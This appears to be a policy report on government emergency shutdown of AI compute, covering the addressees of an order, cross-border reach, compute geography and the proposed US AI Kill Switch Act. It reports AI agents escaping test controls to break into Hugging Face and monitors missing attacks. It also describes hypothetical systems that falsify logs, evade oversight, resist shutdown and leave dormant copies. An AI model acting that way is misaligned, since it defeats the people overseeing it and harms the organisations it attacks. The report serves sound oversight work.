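# Emergency shutdown of AI compute: how far a government's order reaches across countries

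## What an emergency shutdown of AI compute involves

In an emergency shutdown of AI compute, the machines that train or run an artificial intelligence system are stopped at short notice on a government's order. *AI compute* means the specialised chips used for this work and the data centres that house them. An *emergency shutdown power* is the legal authority to order such a stop, or a milder step such as slowing a system down. The order's *addressee* is the party that has to carry it out, such as the model's developer, a cloud operator, a data-centre owner, a network carrier or an electricity utility. A government has authority over only some of these parties, and each controls a different part of the machinery. Depending on the addressee, an order may therefore stop a model worldwide, shut down a single building, or have no lasting effect.

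Emergency shutdown became a pressing subject in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing AI models. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company found the activity through its own alarms only on 19 July, eight days after the models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

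Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July break-in, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. In November a panel convened by California's governor recommended that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown when a developer refuses to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system in July had done what it was told to do. He also doubted that a government could use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. OpenAI's account weakens his first point, since no human directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The bill's scope gives some support to his second. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes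 that the bill excludes incidents inside structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties, whereas the July break-in began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

### From chip to user

The basic hardware is the chip, a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Each server holds several chips, and a data centre holds the servers along with their power supply, cooling and network lines. The *operator* is the company that runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it. It need not own the building or come from the country where the building stands. In a colocation centre, for example, one firm provides the space, power and connections, and its tenants bring their own machines.

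A cloud operator rents out machines on demand. Customers reach them through the *control plane*, the management software that checks each customer's identity and permissions and starts and stops machines. An engineer can use it to stop a server on another continent, so a shutdown at this layer does not require anyone to enter the data center.

A model is a set of files containing its *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training. Anyone who copies the files onto suitable hardware with the right software can run the model there. Many developers keep their weights private, but others publish them. A model with published weights is called an *open-weight model*, and its developer has no practical way to recall it.

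Most people use a private model through the developer's service, which may be a website, an app, or an interface that takes requests from other companies' software. The service checks the account, passes the request to a machine that holds a copy of the weights, and returns the answer. A large service runs copies on many machines at once, which is why, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it, there is no single plug to pull. How precise a shutdown can be also depends on who carries it out. A developer can block one user or one capability, a cloud operator can suspend one customer, and a utility can cut off a meter, which shuts down everything behind it.

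*Training* is the computation on data that produces a model's weights, and *inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers prefer one big site or a few sites with very fast links between them. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 800 years to finish a training run of 10^25 operations, and 10,000 such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would need 29 days.

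Answering a question takes much less computation. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one) it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens, which the same chip could do in half a second. Real systems are slower, because memory is usually the tighter limit and a model of that size needs several chips to hold its weights, but one well-equipped server is still enough. Serving millions of users does require large data centres, but their requests are independent, so an operator can spread the work over any number of sites.

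According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, serving a model takes far less compute than training it, so many more places could host a finished model than could have trained one, and those places are smaller and harder to spot. A regulator who can find every large training site may still have no list of the places where the finished model could run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities, and adds a third for post-training, the further rounds of training that modify an existing model. According to that paper, once a dangerous model exists, limits on training lose much of their relevance and governments have to concentrate on inference.

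### Four things called a kill switch

Lawmakers, companies and journalists use "kill switch" for several different acts. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained in October that it remained "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The confusion is partly about what counts as an emergency. Colgan and colleagues use the research organisation RAND's definition of *loss of control*, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the narrower definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The July incident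 fits the first definition fairly well but hardly fits the second, because OpenAI could begin stopping the runs once it had noticed them.

In *misuse*, a person directs the system to do harm. Colgan and colleagues stress that in a case of misuse there is an owner whom a government can order to act, while in a loss of control there may not be. In a *dangerous training run*, the worry is about a system that does not yet exist.

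The mildest kill switch is withdrawing a model from its users. Within its own service, the developer can refuse new requests, block accounts, switch off one capability, run the model on fewer machines or take it offline altogether. A series of such steps that stops short of full shutdown is called *graduated measures*, a term the AI Kill Switch Act uses in the same sense. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would issue an order for the company to carry out, and would get no button or direct access to developers' servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights so that it could bring the model back if officials later allowed it. Withdrawal suits cases where the developer loses control of a model it still hosts, or where people misuse a model through ordinary accounts, but it has no effect on a copy that somebody else is running.

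A cloud operator can cut off a customer's compute by suspending the account or stopping the machines behind it, whatever software they are running. The model's developer does not need to take part, so this is the natural response to misuse, especially when an attacker has rented machines to run an open-weight model. Companies already sell something similar for use within a single business. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets a business halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

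In a third sense, an emergency shutdown means closing a facility. An amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister shut down data centres as well as individual AI systems. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti of Control AI, the campaign group behind the proposal, says the power should cover cases where attackers use British data centres for cyberattacks, or where someone in Britain develops an AI able to compromise national security on its own. Closing a data centre also deprives all its other tenants of their machines. It makes most sense when officials know which building a system is in but nobody can, or will, stop the software.

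The last sense is a halt to training above a size limit. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, two companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working. Such a limit targets the dangerous training run, and has the advantage that a developer can estimate the total number of operations before the run starts. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to setting compute thresholds or imposing data-centre controls. They rate controls built into chips as much less ready, because these still lack working prototypes and even settled definitions.

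### The ladder of responses

Somebody has to decide whether to try these measures or less disruptive ones first. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options for responding to an out-of-control AI in six steps, with the least precise and most disruptive last.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
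| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network, revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
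| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Officials miss one network path among many |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or compute outside US jurisdiction |

The evidence so far on the first two rungs is mixed at best. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its automated monitors on 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitors missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Human organisation can fail as well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's explanation is that one of its teams had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled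 a related security incident on 5 July were not aware of its significance.

In one case involving the second rung, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials in question and learned that they had already been revoked, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The victim, which the ladder does not list, had apparently acted first.

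Colgan and colleagues illustrate the third rung with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a private model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation centre. The resulting agent spends several weeks gaining unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm falsified logs. The original developer cannot help, because its licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware. An order to the developer, the most obvious addressee, would therefore accomplish nothing. Officials would have to turn to the building, the network or the power supply, the last of which the white paper calls a weak backstop at best.

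Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why a shutdown might have to involve the power grid: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A company might face one of these through bad luck, but a capable and hostile system would try to cause all four together by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore understate the risk.

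Escalating step by step also takes time, and Gruetzemacher reserves it for adversarial cases, in which an AI works against the response. For accidental cases, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically, like the halts on a stock exchange. OpenAI has since moved some way in that direction. Axios reports that the company's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

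### Reach

The white paper covers only US domestic authority, so its ladder shows who would act but not how much AI activity would stop. An order's *reach* is the share of the targeted AI activity, across all countries, that it actually stops. Suppose a developer serves 60 per cent of a model's requests from data centres in one country and 40 per cent from another. If the first country closes all of those data centres on its territory, the reach is at most 60 per cent, and it falls towards zero if the developer can reroute those requests to the second country. An order that makes the developer withdraw the model could have a reach of 100 per cent.

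Whether an order has the same effect in every country depends on whether it binds the addressee, whether the addressee carries it out, and whether the activity stays stopped. A state may claim authority over what is located or happens on its soil (*territorial jurisdiction*) or over its own companies and citizens wherever they act (*nationality jurisdiction*), so a single data centre can easily fall under one state's claim by location and another's by ownership. To carry out the order, the addressee must be willing and must actually control the machines. Even then, restricted AI work may move to machines, providers or countries that the order does not cover, which is called *displacement*.

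In a hypothetical case, an order might bind the parties behind 80 per cent of the activity, those parties might stop 90 per cent of what they run, and half of what they stop might restart elsewhere within a week. The order's reach at the end of the week would then be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36 per cent. This calculation can also underestimate the reach, because a company that cannot easily separate one country's users from the rest may switch a model off for everyone, stopping activity the order did not legally cover.

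Durability is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically while a system stays inside data centres, but are unsure it is feasible at all once copies have spread across personal computers. California's panel made a similar concession about models already running on independent outside servers, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, because a shutdown is unlikely to work against one that moves faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. Even a successful shutdown may be temporary. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on other devices, and that officials who restore power and connections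 before dealing with those copies would face the same problem again.

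## Where AI compute is located and who operates it

Estimates of the United States' share of the world's AI compute range from about 20 per cent to about 75 per cent, depending on what researchers count. Some count chips, some measure electrical capacity, some count the places where customers can rent AI hardware, and some count machines by who owns them, wherever they are. A government planning an emergency shutdown needs to know what compute is on its own soil if it intends to close buildings, and what its companies run at home and abroad if it intends to give them orders.

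### Shares by country

The highest estimate of the US share comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. In its data for May 2025, the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China has 15 per cent. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, have only marginal shares. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG, gives the same US and Chinese figures as estimates for 2025–26 and puts the European Union below 5 per cent. The chart adds little independent support, because MUFG lists Epoch AI among its sources.

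Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, measures the electrical power available to servers in the large data centres of *hyperscale* operators, the companies with the biggest fleets, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Synergy's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* put the US share of this capacity at 54 per cent at the end of 2024, with Europe and China at roughly 15 per cent each. Its later *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* put the US share at 55 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, up from 52 per cent three years earlier.

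Many of those servers store files or run ordinary business software, which is probably why Europe has a much larger share here than on MUFG's chart. Synergy's hyperscale figures also leave out about half of all data-centre capacity. *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that hyperscale operators have 48 per cent, with the rest belonging to smaller colocation firms and to businesses that keep servers on their own premises.

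Epoch AI also estimates that, counting chips wherever they are, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The unit is the *H100-equivalent*, which converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership database to derive a Chinese share of about 11 per cent, measured by the chips' power.

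The table sets these beside a count of cloud locations by Oxford researchers, whose method the next part explains.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of GPU clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Synergy Research Group, late 2025 | Power capacity of hyperscale data centres, by location | 55% | About 15% (end of 2024) | About 30% |
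| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | AI chips, by owner | 71% (five companies) | About 11% | About 18%, including other US owners |
| Oxford researchers' later census | Cloud regions with AI chips, by location | 26 of 132 (20%) | 22 (17%) | 84 (64%), of which 27 in the EU |

China's share of AI compute is the least certain figure here. Buyers who evade US export controls have reason to hide their chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. The estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* varied so widely that the article urged the US government to start monitoring cloud providers. Domestic production does not yet add much to China's share, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

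Within countries, hyperscale capacity is concentrated in a few places. Twenty states or metropolitan areas hold 60 per cent of it, 15 of them in the United States, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). Northern Virginia and greater Beijing together hold 17 per cent. An order to close facilities would therefore heavily affect a few local grids and officials.

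### The census of public clouds

None of these series covers individual countries in much detail. To fill this gap, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, took a census of six large public clouds in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Any paying customer can use a public cloud. Each provider divides its network into *cloud regions*, groups of linked data centres named after a nearby city, and customers have to choose one. The researchers used the providers' websites and customer menus to list every region and note which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there.

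The researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, but China's mostly offered the V100, a chip from 2017. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. US export controls kept the H100 out of Chinese clouds, but they don't explain why most other countries also had older chips.

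Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best GPU that any of the six providers rented out there. The *Compute North* is the 17 countries, including the United States and China, that had the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, both of which are suited to training. The 13 countries of the *Compute South*, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, had only the V100, which may be too slow to train large models but can run trained ones. All other countries are in the *Compute Desert*, where none of the six providers rented out GPUs.

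Ten experts interviewed for the study, three of them from cloud providers, suggested a reason for the pattern. The first big cluster of AI developers grew up in the United States, so providers put their best training hardware there, and developers elsewhere could send their training jobs to it with little loss of performance. Distance matters more for inference, because applications such as voice assistants become annoying to use when the server is far away. If this explanation is right, a few governments could halt most training on public clouds by acting against sites in their own territory, but would find it harder to halt inference this way.

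The census is a poor guide to quantity because it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with many thousands. None of the interviewees would or could supply the numbers. They agreed that US regions probably had more of any given chip, in which case the count understates the US lead. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government machines. It classes a country as a "Compute Desert" if the big clouds rent out no AI hardware there, even if the country has some. Finland is in this category, yet it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs.

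The same team later repeated the exercise with nine providers, adding three European ones. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 regions, of which 132 in 33 countries had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware suitable for training, and the other nine had hardware suitable only for inference. Brazil was the only South American country left on the list, although Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with GPUs in 2023. The researchers may have stopped counting some older chips, so providers did not necessarily remove any machines. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that the nine providers account for over 70 per cent of world spending on public clouds, and that the method still records which chips are available but not how many.

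### Authority over places and over companies

A government needs to know both where data centres are and who runs them, because it can claim authority on either basis. Territorial jurisdiction lets a state order the operator of a data centre on its soil to stop the machines, whatever the operator's nationality. Under international law, it also extends to conduct abroad that has substantial effects in the state's territory. Nationality jurisdiction gives the United States a basis for ordering a US cloud company to stop machines in Frankfurt, if a US statute grants the power.

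Lehdonvirta and colleagues regard territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and one that even the smallest states have. Lehdonvirta told TIME that a government with the infrastructure on its territory "can enforce compliance". If the operator refuses, officials can go to the building. Claims over companies abroad are easier for other states to contest, but governments already make them. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, lets American law-enforcement agencies demand data that US companies hold in any country, though it gives them no power to stop machines.

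Whether a shutdown order works depends partly on which company receives it. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish between the country where the compute is located, the nationality of the company that owns the data centre, and that of the company that supplied the chips. The supplier's home government can block future sales, but that does not stop chips already running. The data centre's owner may not be able to stop them either if another company operates the machines.

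OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Under a 2025 plan that Epoch AI recorded for a large cluster in Abilene, Texas, Oracle would lease the site, Microsoft would lease the cluster from Oracle, and OpenAI would rent it from Microsoft. All three are US companies and the site is in the US, so the US government could send an order to any of them. Abroad, a similar chain may include companies of several nationalities, and the operator is usually the best recipient for a shutdown order because its staff can stop the machines.

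### Who runs data centres outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to trace operators' nationality. It catalogues 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The researchers searched for projects in each of 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the underlying news articles, announcements and industry reports by hand, and stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

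Few projects publish their chip counts, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity. Investment in the projects totals about $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
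| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies operate less than a fifth of the AI projects, but these account for nearly half of the total value because their sites are much larger. A government that counted buildings would therefore badly underestimate how much of the compute in its country is run by US companies. US companies had some role, such as supplier, owner or financier, in 93 per cent of AI projects by value. That figure is a poor guide to who could shut down the compute, since a financier has no access to the machines.

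Richardson and colleagues also compared the US and China country by country. US companies were the only source of operator-linked investment value in 26 countries across the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East. Chinese companies were the only source in eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. US companies usually had the larger share in these countries, except in Namibia, where the value was evenly split.

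The biggest gap in the data is that 36 per cent of the value has no identified operator. Planned projects may account for some of it, since developers often announce a site before they choose who will run it. Among projects with a known operator, US companies run about 75 per cent by value, but whether that holds for the rest is unknown. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa have large projects with no identified US or Chinese operator.

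### How much compute one state's orders can claim

Location and nationality can be put together in a simple formula. Suppose a state hosts a share *T* of the world's compute, and its companies run a share *a* of everything outside its borders. The share that its orders can claim is then

*T* + (1 − *T*)*a*

The first term is the compute that the state can claim by territory, and the second is the extra compute it can claim only through the nationality of its companies. For the United States, Richardson and colleagues take *T* = 0.54 from Synergy and *a* = 0.48 from their own catalogue, which gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 0.76. If *a* is instead 0.56, the share for AI projects, the result is about 0.80.

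About 22 per cent of world compute (the second term in the first calculation) would then be in other countries but under US management. Each host country also has a claim to the machines on its territory and could give a contrary order.

The 76 per cent figure is only an illustration. *T* is a share of electrical capacity and *a* is a share of money, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing in different places because wages, land prices and bulk discounts vary. Neither number covers AI chips alone. The catalogue also ends in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom.

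The catalogue also underrepresents the sites that US companies are least likely to run, because China's projects are hard to find in public sources. Synergy's figures allow a rough correction. If the United States has 54 per cent of world capacity and China has about 15 per cent, 31 per cent is left in other countries. If US companies run none of the capacity in China and half of the capacity in those other countries, the US claim falls to 0.54 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.69. Half is roughly US companies' share of the catalogue once Chinese companies' sites in China are taken out.

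Other assumptions raise the estimate. The original calculation treats every unidentified operator as non-American. If those operators resembled the known ones, *a* would be 0.75 and the US claim 0.89. Using Epoch AI's three-quarters for *T* and the catalogue's 56 per cent for AI projects also gives 0.89. As a partial check, five US companies alone owned 71 per cent of AI chips at the end of 2025. A range of about 0.7 to 0.9 therefore seems reasonable for the United States, though the estimates are not accurate to two decimal places.

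No other state gains much reach from the data centres its companies run abroad. China hosts perhaps 15 per cent of the world's compute, but data centres run by Chinese companies outside China account for only about 1 per cent of the value in the catalogue, so China's claim hardly exceeds what it has at home. European governments also have large territorial claims over data centres, but few of their companies run big ones abroad.

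New construction will change both inputs. Almost half of the nearly 1,500 large data centres that companies plan to build are in the United States, according to Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026). The large foreign projects in Epoch AI's 2025 list include a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and then operate with US companies. The Emirates had no cloud region with GPUs in the 2023 census. A campus like this would lower *T* but raise *a*, so the US claim would change little. By contrast, a one-gigawatt site that Reliance Industries plans in India would count toward neither if Reliance ran it alone.

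Richardson and colleagues point out that even when a government claims authority, its actual control depends on its power to enforce its order, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states. The 76 per cent is at most the share whose operators a suitable US law could bind.

### The same order in different countries

The effects of a shutdown order also vary widely between countries, which a worldwide average doesn't show. The same formula works for the AI services that one country's people use. Let *h* be the share of those services that runs on US soil, and *u* the share of the remainder that US companies run elsewhere. If Washington ordered a full shutdown, it could claim authority over a share *h* + (1 − *h*)*u* of those services. The figures below are invented examples for three real types of country.

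| Type of country | Services run on US soil | Services run on local soil | US companies' share of what runs outside the US | Share a US order can claim | Share the local government can claim by territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of US-run data centres | 20% | 80% | 90% | 92% | 80% |
| Country with domestic operators | 10% | 90% | 10% | 19% | 90% |
| Country with almost no AI compute | 70% | 0% | 90% | 97% | 0% |

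Ireland is close to the first type. Dublin is the only European market in Synergy's top twenty, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe Ireland as an infrastructure hub for some of the large clouds. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, forecast that six US companies' data centres there will use more than 15 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, approaching half of local generation. The US government could try to stop such sites through their parent companies, and the Irish government could order them closed. An Irish closure would also affect people elsewhere in Europe whose requests those machines handle, so a small host country can have considerable power over its neighbours' services.

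China is the clearest example of the second type. It has its own large cloud companies, and a US order to US operators would leave most of its machines running. According to ITPro, the Oxford researchers found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI compute on their own soil run by domestic cloud companies. Counting smaller local providers, which the census left out, might add a few more countries, and some governments are paying for "sovereign" clouds in the hope of joining this group.

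India has both American-run and domestic AI compute. It had nine cloud regions in the 2023 census, three of them with GPUs, and it also has large projects with no known US or Chinese operator. A US order could stop American clouds in India while domestic machines kept running. The effect of an order against one dangerous model would depend on which of those machines held a copy. An order against a US cloud company would hurt Indian businesses that rent its servers much more than those that rent from other providers.

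Most countries are closer to the third type. Kenya, for example, has data centres run by both US and Chinese operators, but the later census found public cloud AI hardware in only one African country, South Africa. A Kenyan hospital that uses a large American model through the cloud therefore probably depends on machines in another country. A foreign government's shutdown order could cut off the service, and the Kenyan government could neither overrule the order nor close the data centre itself. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think rich countries without cloud AI hardware could compensate through diplomatic influence or by building their own, but see few such prospects for poorer ones.

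## The legal powers that exist or have been proposed

A government's claim to authority over a data centre or company is of little use in an emergency unless an official has the legal power to issue an order. The European Union, China and Australia have laws in force that could serve, although legislators wrote them mainly for other purposes, such as product safety and defence against hackers. American and British legislators have drafted powers specifically for AI emergencies, but these are still proposals.

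### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their approval or prior permission from a court.

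The addressee is a "covered entity", a company that meets three conditions: it operates a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one; it offers that system to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar; and it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A cloud operator that sells access to another company's model could meet all three, so an order could be addressed to it as well as to the model's developer. A colocation firm that supplies only space and power could not meet all three.

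An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The number of operations this buys depends on the price. If a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly six times the limit in the Sanders and Casar bills. If the rental price halved, $100 million would buy twice as many operations, and some systems would no longer be covered unless the secretary changed the definition. The secretary could do so through the annual rule the bill requires, which updates the definitions of both the companies and the systems covered. One factor to consider in that rule is how a developer makes its model weights available.

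The revenue test counts money earned from "such technology" in the preceding calendar year. A model released in January has no revenue from the preceding year, so if each new model counts as a separate technology, the newest systems would be outside the bill for months after release. Officials would presumably treat a developer's successive models as one technology, but the text is ambiguous.

The secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident counts if the AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also counts if unintended conduct by the system kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Only this last kind requires harm, so officials could act against a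 system that had disabled its monitors even if it had not damaged anything.

An emergency order is harder to justify in cases of misuse. Suppose a group is using a commercial model to plan an attack, and the model is doing what the group asks. To issue an order before anybody is hurt, the secretary would have to argue that the group's goal counts as one the developer did not intend. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only to describe the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare, not as a ground for an emergency order.

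The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing. The July break-in started in such a test. Officials could still argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably reply that the exclusion still applied. The German broadcaster DW was more pessimistic, concluding that a kill switch would not stop a product still in testing, such as the OpenAI model involved in July.

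### What a company would have to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In an emergency, the secretary could order any of these. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could presumably include milder steps too, since the list isn't exhaustive.

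When writing the rule, the secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures, including slowing inference, cutting the compute allocated to a system, disabling one capability, and moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The last measure partly addresses a warning from Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt businesses overnight. Barlet also warns that a switch could do economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. The secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but the bill does not guarantee that a hospital or a bank would have a backup ready.

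On receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government could then check by audit or on-site inspection. The deadline for these follow-up steps is "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline for the stop itself, so the secretary would have to put one in the order.

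A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A government error could keep a model offline for about a week before anyone had to reconsider it, and for longer if the company went to court. But letting companies hold off on obeying while they appealed would be worse in a real emergency, because one with good lawyers could delay a shutdown until it was pointless.

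A company that disobeys an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. For a company at the $500 million threshold, a day's fine equals about 15 days of revenue from the system. A company earning $50 billion a year from its AI would take in that amount in a few hours. The government can impose the fines only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so its quicker remedy would be to ask the Attorney General to seek a court order. DW's point that the bill still relies on profit-driven companies to cooperate is fair, particularly in the first hours.

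Another provision weakens the duty to keep a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could try to rely on this, even though a repair three weeks later would be too late to help.

### What falls outside the Kill Switch Act

The largest gap is internal use. A company that ran a very capable model only for its own research, trading or cyber operations would not be a covered entity on account of that model. If it sold a different covered model, officials might argue that it was already a covered entity and that the order could extend to its private system. The more natural reading is that an order can apply only to technology the company offers to third parties. On that reading, the bill would not cover a leading laboratory's unreleased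 system, which is the one it is most likely to lose control of first.

The bill also exempts anyone who operates or provides a covered system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A government agency running its own model would normally fall outside the bill because it has no sales. A startup that spent $150 million training a model and earned $300 million from it would also fall outside.

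A developer that only publishes weights for download arguably offers no hosted service, and it cannot recall the copies anyway. Companies that host an open-weight model may be covered, but only if they are large enough. The listed actions do not cover training, so the secretary could order a company to shut down an existing system but has no express power to stop it from training the next one. The bill also gives the secretary no authority over data-centre landlords, network carriers or electricity suppliers, which come under other laws.

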